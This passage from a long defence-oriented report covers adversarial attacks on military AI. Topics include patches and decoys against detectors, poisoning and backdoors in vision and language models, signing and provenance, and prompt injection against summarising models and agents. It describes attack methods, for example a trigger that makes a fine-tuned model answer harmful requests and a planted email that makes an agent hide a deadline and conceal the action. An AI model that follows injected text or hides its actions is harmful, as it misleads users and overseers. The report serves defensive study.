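They also thought that video would defeat even an excellent patch. If a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames, then at 30 frames a second the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for good software to track it. That average may overstate the defender's chances, since neighbouring frames look alike and a patch that works from one angle can work for a whole pass. When a satellite takes only one photograph a day, the detector has no other frames that day in which to find a vehicle it missed.

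The radar tests simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back to 56%. Reflectors also attract attention, and a commander might send a drone to look closer.

For radio intercepts, the team compared a sophisticated attack with two crude ones on software that recognises speakers by voice. The software correctly identified 82% of unaltered Mandarin clips. The sophisticated attack, an optimised distortion that listeners can't hear, lowered this to 70%. Adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate to 32%. The optimised attack was at a disadvantage because it was designed to fool transcription software. When the researchers plotted the clips by their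 acoustic features, the crudely altered clips formed separate clusters, but those with the optimised distortion were much harder to tell apart from the unaltered ones.

Woo and Lee's results partly weaken the RAND finding, because their roof-sized patches worked at about 130 and 200 feet, above the height at which the Jeep's patches failed. Height matters less than the number of pixels covering the patch, which also depends on the lens and the sensor. The sharpest commercial satellites record roughly 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so Woo and Lee's roof patch would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, too few for a complex pattern, and each ground strip would be narrower than one pixel. Low-flying drones are therefore much more vulnerable to printed patches than satellites are, and the RAND conclusion holds up best for distant sensors.

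Other specialists agree that an enemy has easier options. Smith and Ingram repeat the warning that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real operations. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a report on testing in the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

The RAND study is limited in two ways that matter for detection: it covers only hiding, leaving decoys for later work, and it relies on defenders discovering the attack. Zhang and colleagues write that once someone has identified an attack, updating the model against it is often trivial, and the new software can be distributed within hours. They give no such figure for the time needed to notice an attack, which they describe as highly variable and dependent on luck, the frequency of spot checks, and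 statistical alerts.

### GARD and SABER

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited bidders to a meeting about Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop new defences for machine learning (DARPA, 2019). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. The programme was to find defences against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

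Its best-documented products are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and software to the public, including Armory, a platform for running the same evaluation repeatedly, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. Shared tests make it harder to publish a defence that works only under conditions its inventors chose.

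Testing on fielded equipment came later. DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in March 2025. DARPA starts from a premise close to RAND's but draws a more cautious conclusion. On its *SABER* page, it acknowledges that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield are largely unknown rather than small. Researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

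The SABER programme is to build a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with four stages, in which the team attacks already developed systems in battlefield-like exercises. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says researchers know many ways to degrade AI but have not fully explored how an adversary could combine them to do real harm.

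DARPA's SABER programme covers attacks on the software that runs a model as well as attacks on its inputs, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The programme excludes language models, so its results could apply to the brigade's detector and drone but would have little bearing on the summary that reaches the commander. Proposals were due on 6 May 2025, so a full 24 months of work cannot end before May 2027.

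### Tyres, silhouettes and decoys

Satellite images from August 2023 show Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. This is the best-known recent case of armed forces apparently disguising equipment to deceive software, though much of what people say about it is inference.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a CSIS event that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose in using the tyres, but the remarks it quotes describe only their effect on models. Business Insider reported more cautiously that the tactic can confuse weapons searching for a plane.

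The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* put forward its own theory in 2023 that the tyres could break up an aircraft's heat signature and so mislead Ukrainian cruise missiles that compare an infrared image with a stored one. Ukraine had begun using such missiles by then, which fits the theory. A NATO official gave CNN a different explanation, according to the news site Aussiedlerbote, saying "We suspect it's for drone defense". It is unknown whether the tyres ever saved a bomber. A missile that matches images may also contain no learned model, in which case the tyres would be a way to deceive older software.

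Even so, Moore's example shows that an enemy may not need to steal a model's weights or solve an optimisation problem to deceive it. Putting tyres on a plane's wings works if the training photographs contain no planes that look like that. An analyst who opened the image would notice the tyres immediately and could label new examples for retraining. But Moore worried that retraining might be too slow. If it takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

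Decoys work in the opposite direction. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to lure missile seekers away from the real aircraft, according to The War Zone. Ukraine has used decoys even more. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because analysis software had become too good. He thought a decoy would have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

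Human analysts are more likely to examine an enemy's decoys than its disguised weapons. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues used, analysts can look at only a small part of the incoming imagery, so they check the model's detections and leave the rest. They therefore review a decoy launcher that the model flags, but not a disguised launcher that it misses. Large numbers of decoys can still succeed by using up the analysts' time. If the force starts to ignore its detector as a result, that might also help an enemy with real launchers to protect.

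### Why a filter for altered images is hard to build

Researchers have proposed many filters that inspect each image before the detector uses it and reject those that someone has altered. Building such a filter looks easier than making the detector itself reliable, since the filter doesn't have to work out what the image shows. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these filters in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and bypassed them all. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use.

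*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It compares ordinary classifiers, which must label every image, with rejecting classifiers, which may also refuse an image as suspicious. A rejecting classifier counts as robust at distance ε for a given image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. A program that refuses everything fails this definition because it refuses unaltered images too.

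His theorem is that anyone who has a rejecting classifier that is robust at distance ε can build from it an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, with no higher error rate. The construction is short:

1. Give the possibly altered image to the rejecting classifier. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the one received for any that it accepts, and use the label it gives that one.

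Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and an enemy has altered a photograph by at most 4. The search will find an image that the rejecting classifier accepts, because the classifier accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the altered one. Any image the search finds is within 4 levels of the altered photograph, and so within 8 levels of the original. Within that distance, every label the rejecting classifier gives is correct, so the new program returns the right answer.

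The search in the second step would take far too long for a modern neural network, so nobody can use the construction to build a working detector. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data resisted alterations of 4 levels for about 79% of images. A claim that a filter handled alterations of 8 levels for 90% of images would imply that an ordinary classifier could handle 4 levels for 90%, a breakthrough that nobody had reported. The claims for 12 of the 14 published filters he examined implied results far beyond those of the best known classifiers.

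Tramèr argues from the available evidence that a shortage of training data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. His construction needs no extra data, so he would still find the implied classifier implausible even if it were allowed to be too slow for practical use. That judgement is empirical and could change. The theorem shows only that a filter this good would be about as surprising as a classifier that resists attacks half the size, not that detection is impossible.

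The proof also assumes an attacker who always finds the worst alteration within ε. Many real attackers will find weaker ones, which a filter may catch. The proof does not require a particular measure of distance, so it can cover a patch if distance is measured by the number of pixels changed. But a filter that is robust to patches up to a certain size may not be robust to a larger one, and the attacker chooses the size.

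The theorem is less restrictive for defenders who use information that the enemy cannot alter, because such information makes both tasks easier. A radar image of the farm would be one example, as long as the enemy hasn't also put a reflector there.

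## Corrupted training data, supplied models and updates

An adversary who changes the detector's behaviour before the brigade receives it has to do so only once, because every copy of the weights then carries the change, whereas an enemy using patches, tyres or decoys has to put them in place for every vehicle.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker can implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by gaining control of the training computers or the finished weights.

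### From collection to field update

Suppose the brigade's detector began as a general vision model that a company had trained on photographs from the web. The imagery agency trained it further on drone and satellite images that contractors had labelled. An integrator then compressed it to run on the drone's computer. The brigade receives a new version every few months, but sees only the final file and, perhaps, a table of test scores.

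An attacker can tamper with the images used to train a model. In *AutoDetect*, a TNO study, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write that military developers are also beginning to rely on public datasets and pretrained models. Many large image datasets are lists of web links. If the owner of a linked site lets its domain expire, someone else can buy the domain and replace the image. A developer who later downloads the dataset then gets a different image from the one the curator saw.

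Poisoning training data can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, estimates that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000 and can cost just $60. Wikipedia also publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so a false edit made just beforehand can enter the copy before anyone corrects it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

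Contractors who label the images can also falsify the labels. A contractor paid by an enemy could mark launchers as buses, or leave them unmarked so that training treats them as background. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that language-model developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how practical such infiltration would be than about poisoning web content.

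Someone with access to the training computers can change a model's weights directly, without altering the training data. After training, an intruder can replace the stored model file or tamper with the tools that compress it. Each update gives attackers most of these opportunities again.

### Lost accuracy and hidden triggers

Suppose the imagery agency keeps 1,000 labelled images of launchers for testing, and a detector trained on clean data finds the launcher in 900 of them. If an adversary mislabels enough of the training images at random, the next version might find only 750. Anyone who compares the two scores will know something has gone wrong, though careless labelling could cause the same drop.

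Now suppose the poisoned images train the detector to ignore any launcher with a certain marking on its roof. None of the 1,000 test images contains the marking, so the detector still finds 900 launchers. The test accurately measures how often the detector finds unmarked launchers, but not whether it finds marked ones.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it. A trigger of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values. A careful attacker also tries to prevent similar inputs from activating the backdoor, since these would give a tester more chances to find it by accident. Backdoor researchers therefore measure how the model behaves with the trigger, without it, and with something that resembles it. Searching the finished weights for a backdoor requires different methods.

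Inspecting the data before training can help, depending on how much of it the attacker has altered. If a share r of the examples is poisoned, a random check of k examples has a 1 − (1 − r)^k chance of including at least one poisoned example. With 30% of the images poisoned, a check of 20 has a 99.9% chance of including one. With 0.1% poisoned, the chance falls to 2%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 images to raise it to 95%. The inspector would also have to recognise the poisoned image as wrong.

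### Poisoned photographs of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested whether poisoning works on detectors of military vehicles. They found no large public collection of suitable images, so they built a small one, MilCivVeh, from material available online. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects, each a civilian car, military truck or military tank.

The researchers adapted an existing attack called BadDet. They inserted a small coloured square into a chosen share of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck". The detector was supposed to learn to associate the square with trucks, so that it would later mislabel a tank photographed with the square in view. The researchers preferred a patch to invisible noise because an enemy could print one.

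They then trained two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned images. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Attack success is the share of poisoned test samples the detector labels as trucks. The ranges cover nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels on a side.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
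|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack succeeded about half the time at best, and only when accuracy on clean images had fallen so far that an ordinary test would reveal a problem. With 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy fell much less, but the attack rarely worked. The BadDet paper had reported better results on everyday photographs, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard datasets when 30% of the images were poisoned.

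The detectors also mislabelled clean images as trucks, often at least as frequently as they mislabelled images with the square. They had apparently learned from the false labels that many kinds of vehicle are trucks, and may have learned little about the square. The researchers had tried to implant a backdoor, but the poisoning mostly lowered accuracy instead.

The researchers doubt that the attack is practical in its present form. An inspector could notice that a fifth or more of the labels are wrong, and a correctly labelled test set would expose the damage. The attack's success also had no clear relation to the size of the square, so an attacker would have to experiment, presumably without access to the defender's training process. But the researchers warn that subtler attacks exist for models that assign one label to a whole image. Some of these leave the labels correct and require far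 fewer poisoned images. An equivalent for object detectors would be harder to find.

### Finding the poisoned images

The same researchers built AutoDetect, a filter to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of scene well and unfamiliar patterns badly.

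1. The researchers trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs from MS COCO, a large public dataset.
2. They ran it on a small set of images that they knew to be clean, 99 in the case of MilCivVeh. They averaged the rebuilding error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels and fitted a bell curve to the results.
3. For each new image, they took the square with the largest error. If that error was above a chosen point on the curve, such as the 95th percentile, they flagged the image.

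The filter needs only the images, so a developer can use it with any detector. The researchers scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect filter.

AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two larger sets of everyday photographs. An earlier filter, PAD, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the other two. Methods for spotting flaws in factory products did little better than guessing, probably because these photographs vary much more than factory images do.

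The filter failed on small patches because it averages the error over a square that is mostly clean. On MS COCO, the score fell from 0.965 for a patch of 25 by 25 pixels to 0.802 for 20 by 20 and 0.503 for 10 by 10. Using smaller squares raised the score for the smallest patch only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches that small can poison a model at all, but in their own table, the most successful attack on YOLOv10 with 30% of the images poisoned used the 10-pixel patch. That result may be due more to the false labels than to the patch.

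Half the images in the filter's test sets were poisoned, but a real collection would probably contain a far smaller share. On one of the everyday datasets, the filter classified 95% of images correctly. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of both clean and poisoned images, and 100 images in a collection of 10,000 are poisoned. It would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Most of the flags would be false, but a person would have 590 images to check instead of 10,000.

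The evidence applies only loosely to the brigade's drone. Most MilCivVeh images show vehicles from ground level, with large objects in view, and the researchers added all the patches digitally. They did not test whether removing the flagged images produces a reliable detector.

### The 250-document experiment

The percentage of training data that an attacker controls can be a misleading measure of how difficult poisoning is. Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so that share would amount to an impractical number of documents. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

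The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 fragments per weight, or 260 billion fragments for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text for each model. They trained each combination from three random starting points, which made 72 models in total.

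Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random fragments. The aim was to train the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant.

The measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If a language model gives the i-th of n fragments the probability pᵢ, based on the fragments before it, then

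perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A text in which every fragment has a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of all four sizes by the end of training. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

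The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large, but had much the same effect on both. If the documents in the largest collection averaged 1,000 fragments each, it would contain about 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

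The pattern also held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. The researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with publicly available weights, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests as usual and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor.

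### Why "any size" overstates the result

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights. Developers have released models with hundreds of billions, and they often train on much more text per weight than the researchers did. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents can poison a language model of every size. The trend across the four sizes tested makes it plausible that the number of documents needed would stay low in larger models, but nobody tested this.

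The behaviour was also simple, since a model that writes gibberish at a trigger has learned only one crude association. To leave launchers out of a summary whenever a certain village appears, a model would have to learn something more selective, which might take more examples. Souly and colleagues leave open whether it does.

They also did not test whether a backdoor implanted at this stage survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from planted documents to a finished product. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

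They did show that a tiny share of the data can be enough. In the vehicle experiment, MilCivVeh is so small that 30 per cent of it amounts to fewer than 440 images, the same order of magnitude as 250 documents. If the absolute number also mattered most for object detectors, an attacker would need to poison a much smaller share of a larger dataset, and the false labels would do less damage to ordinary accuracy. Neither study tested this.

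### Supplied weights and hardware

An armed force that buys a finished model usually doesn't receive the training data, so it cannot inspect the data. Training the model further on clean mission data may weaken a backdoor, as the German-switching experiment suggests, but the force would not know whether the model had a backdoor or how much training was enough.

Tampering with a chip can change a detector's output while leaving the model's weights intact. If someone altered the design or manufacture of the processor that performs the detector's billions of multiplications and additions, the processor could return wrong results under rare conditions. The brigade could run the same images on processors from a different manufacturer and compare the boxes the detector draws. Small rounding differences are normal, so the brigade would have to decide how large a difference to treat as suspicious.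 The comparison would reveal the fault only if one of the test images set it off.

An attack built into a processor would have to survive years of design and production, and whoever planted it might not know which model the chip would run. Corrupting data or weights looks easier for most adversaries. But a tampered processor would affect every model that runs on it and could undermine the software that checks for other kinds of tampering.

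### Retraining on mission data

The enemy partly controls what the brigade's drone photographs, so the brigade's own footage is not necessarily safer than photographs from the web, even though a trusted unit collected it. An enemy who expects the brigade to retrain its detector on that footage can show the drone decoys or unusual markings for months, without entering a network.

The main protection is to have experienced analysts label each image independently, so that any decoy they recognise becomes a useful training example. If contractors save time by accepting the old detector's boxes, both its missed targets and its false detections become errors in the new training data. A launcher it missed under netting is then treated as background, and the next detector may miss such launchers more consistently.

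The NSA guidance says that developers must verify and validate a system each time they introduce new data or user feedback, and must protect that material as carefully as the original training data. One way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on a sealed set of test images to which mission data is never added. This would expose a general loss of accuracy, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the set. Keeping the old weights also lets the brigade return to the earlier version.

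Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models limits the time for such comparisons.

### Whether a supplier can alter a deployed model

How easily a company can change a model it has supplied depends largely on who controls the weights. If the company runs the model on its own servers and the customer sends queries to it, the company can replace the model overnight. If the weights are on a network the company cannot access, it can change them only through an update that the customer installs.

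During its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon feared that the company might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during a war, according to *Pentagon claims Anthropic could sabotage AI in war* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that the company had never been able to do this and lacked the necessary access, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

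The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The evidence on access after delivery favours Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says it is undisputed that the company has no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, and notes that the government had backed away from its claim to the contrary. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot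 change the model's behaviour. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

Any supplier has great influence over a model's behaviour before delivery. In September 2026, the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon under a different and broader law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as that law uses the term, by training it to refuse certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive. The dissenting judge would have limited the term to subversive or deceptive acts. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

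A restriction that a supplier announces is very different from a secret backdoor, but both can arrive in weights the customer cannot interpret, and an update can change either. A customer who controls the network can refuse an update, delay it or test it first.

### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing lets the brigade check that it has received exactly the file the supplier approved. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number. Even a tiny change produces a completely different hash. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

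The supplier has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the brigade obtains in advance through a trusted route. Signing and checking then work as follows:

1. The supplier computes h = hash(weights file).
2. It uses the private key to compute a signature, s, for h.
3. It sends the brigade the weights file and s.
4. The brigade computes h′ from the file that it received and uses the public key to check whether s is a valid signature for h′.

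If an intruder changes one weight after the supplier signs the file, the file's hash will no longer match the signed hash and the check will fail. The intruder cannot produce a new signature without the supplier's private key. But if someone corrupts the training images before the supplier finishes the model, the supplier hashes and signs the poisoned weights, the brigade receives the same weights, and the check passes.

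| Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes one weight after signing | Fails |
| An integrator compresses the signed model for a drone | Fails, until the integrator signs the new file |
| An adversary poisoned the training data before signing | Passes |
| A dishonest employee implanted a backdoor before signing | Passes |
| A thief signs an altered model with the supplier's stolen key | Passes, until the supplier withdraws the key |
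| An intruder sends an old, flawed version that the supplier once signed | Passes, unless the brigade also checks the version |

A valid signature on the original model does not cover the compressed copy used in flight. The integrator has to sign that copy separately, and someone has to test it.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

Signatures on the weights have to be combined with records of how the supplier made the weights. This kind of record, called provenance, is a verifiable account of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. For the brigade's detector, it would show which drone took an image, who labelled it, who later corrected the label and which training run used the image.

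An intruder who can change the data may also try to change the record. One common defence is to make each entry depend on the one before:

hash of entry = hash(change, author, time, hash of previous entry)

Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. To hide the change, an intruder would have to rewrite every later entry, and signatures and independent copies make that difficult.

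A ledger of changes to training data does not show whether a change was honest. If a contractor with valid access relabels 300 launchers as buses, the ledger will contain 300 valid entries. Once someone notices the false labels, however, investigators can use the ledger to find everything else the contractor changed and every model trained on the altered data.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a system's components, such as the base model and its version, the datasets, the software libraries and the tools that converted the weights, ideally with a hash for each. If researchers discover that a public image collection is poisoned, a force with complete lists can search them for systems that used it. Without such lists, it would have to ask every supplier, and some might not know.

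A contractor who builds on a commercial language model can name the model in the list, but probably cannot identify the web pages in its training data. Even an accurate list can include a dataset that nobody has yet found to be poisoned.

### The 2025 guidance on data security

The NSA and its partner agencies ask defence contractors, operators of national security systems and others to use reliable data sources, record the data's history in a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations, and check hashes whenever data is stored or moved. The originator should sign the data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

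Much of the rest is conventional security: access controls, encryption, secure storage and deletion, and regular risk assessments. The agencies also recommend trusted computing infrastructure, including secure enclaves, where software can process data in isolation. The ten main practices deal with data and do not include signing the finished weights, so following them would not by itself protect a model between training and delivery.

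The agencies recommend countering poisoning by searching for anomalies before training and cleaning the data before every process that changes the weights. Curators of linked datasets should publish a hash for each item, and users should discard any download that doesn't match. This check would catch a picture that someone replaced after the curator listed it, but not one that was malicious from the start. Developers who gather text and images from across the web can require the same item to appear on many separate sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

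Buyers of a finished model should ask its developer to describe the training data and certify that it contained no *known* compromised material. A developer could honestly sign such a certificate for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The agencies acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call such filtering a "best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it until there are better ways of establishing trust. A force that buys a commercial language model still depends on such data, because the developer has already trained the model on it.

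## Manipulating language models through the text they read

A language model can write a misleading summary even if its training data is clean and its weights carry a valid signature, because an adversary may have written some of the text it summarises. The brigade's fusion software attaches social media posts, web pages and intercepted messages to each case, and the adversary can write any of these.

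### Instructions and data in one stream

When the analyst asks about the farm, the integrator's software assembles a prompt. The software starts with standing instructions, such as an instruction to summarise the linked records in four sentences, and adds the analyst's question, the records and any attached documents. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text fragments and extends it.

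Older software can keep commands and data apart. A programmer can fix a database command in advance, and the database will then treat whatever a user types as a value to look up, even if it looks like another command. Language models have no equivalent barrier. Developers mark where each part of the prompt begins and train the model to prioritize the integrator's instructions over any in a document, but this is only a tendency, and some inputs defeat it. A model that ignored every instruction in a document could not do some ordinary work, such as carrying out the steps in a maintenance manual.

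In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can also plant false content, without any instruction, in sources that the model retrieves. The model then works as designed and accurately summarises false information. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts both corrupted training data and corrupted reference sources as data poisoning. The two need different defences, because cleaning the training data does not protect the model from a corrupted web page that it retrieves later.

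### What the analyst would see

Suppose the enemy uses prompt injection to hide the launcher. Someone comments on the villager's post about army trucks and includes an instruction in the comment. The fusion software then attaches the whole page to the case. If the model follows the instruction, it leaves out the farm or calls the vehicle a bus. The analyst sees four fluent sentences in the usual format. The analyst might find the comment by opening the post, unless the enemy has put the text in a part of the page that browsers don't display.

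Suppose the enemy instead plants false reports, on several local news sites and social media accounts, that a bus company is using the farm as a depot. The model writes that imagery shows a possible launcher but that open sources describe the vehicles as buses. If the analyst follows the links, every page will support that description.

Comparing the summary with its sources can therefore expose the injection, because the detector's box is still in the record but missing from the summary. The same comparison would not reveal the problem with the bus depot. To detect that, the analyst would have to ask who runs the sites, when the reports first appeared and whether they derive from one another. Hershkovitz notes that the user of an AI system may never see the original manipulation, only its effects on the output.

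### When the model can act

An agent can do more damage than a model that only writes summaries. Suppose the integrator lets the brigade's model query a logistics database, send messages and request drone flights. An enemy without an account on the brigade's network could then use an instruction in a planted document to make the agent look up units' positions and send them to an outside address, or send a drone to the wrong end of the district while the launcher moves.

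Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition with 41 scenarios of this type. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its answer, so the user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The action would still appear in the agent's log, but the researchers think such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

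Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the damage that manipulation can do. The integrator can restrict the agent to the records of the current case, allow messages only to a fixed list of recipients, and require a person to approve each drone flight. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model follows an injected instruction. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that stop untrusted text from determining which action the agent takes next. For example, a model without tools could read the documents and fill in fixed fields, such as place and vehicle type, and a second model with tools would receive only those fields. Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In this approach, software generally tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that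 depend on an untrusted source.

These limits protect actions much better than content. A model without tools can still omit the launcher, and "bus" is as valid an entry in the vehicle field as "launcher". Human approval also adds little if the approver's only information is the agent's explanation for requesting the drone.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

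Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. But the rates also include failed attempts by participants who were still learning. When the researchers took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model and ran them against all the models, success ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so buying models from several suppliers would not necessarily have stopped it.

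The concealment results are more encouraging for defenders because many hijacked agents gave some clue in their answers, though a busy user might have missed it. Based on the published rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answer also passed the concealment test in about 53% of the cases where it took the harmful action, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5.

Newer models resist injection better. In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 in a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The card included a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own test results, which iAfrica summarised in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The table gives Opus 5's results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.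 The benchmark and the tracker each give one rate per model, with no separate figure for added safeguards.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Added safeguards | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, early 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | – | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, early 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | – | 2.0% |
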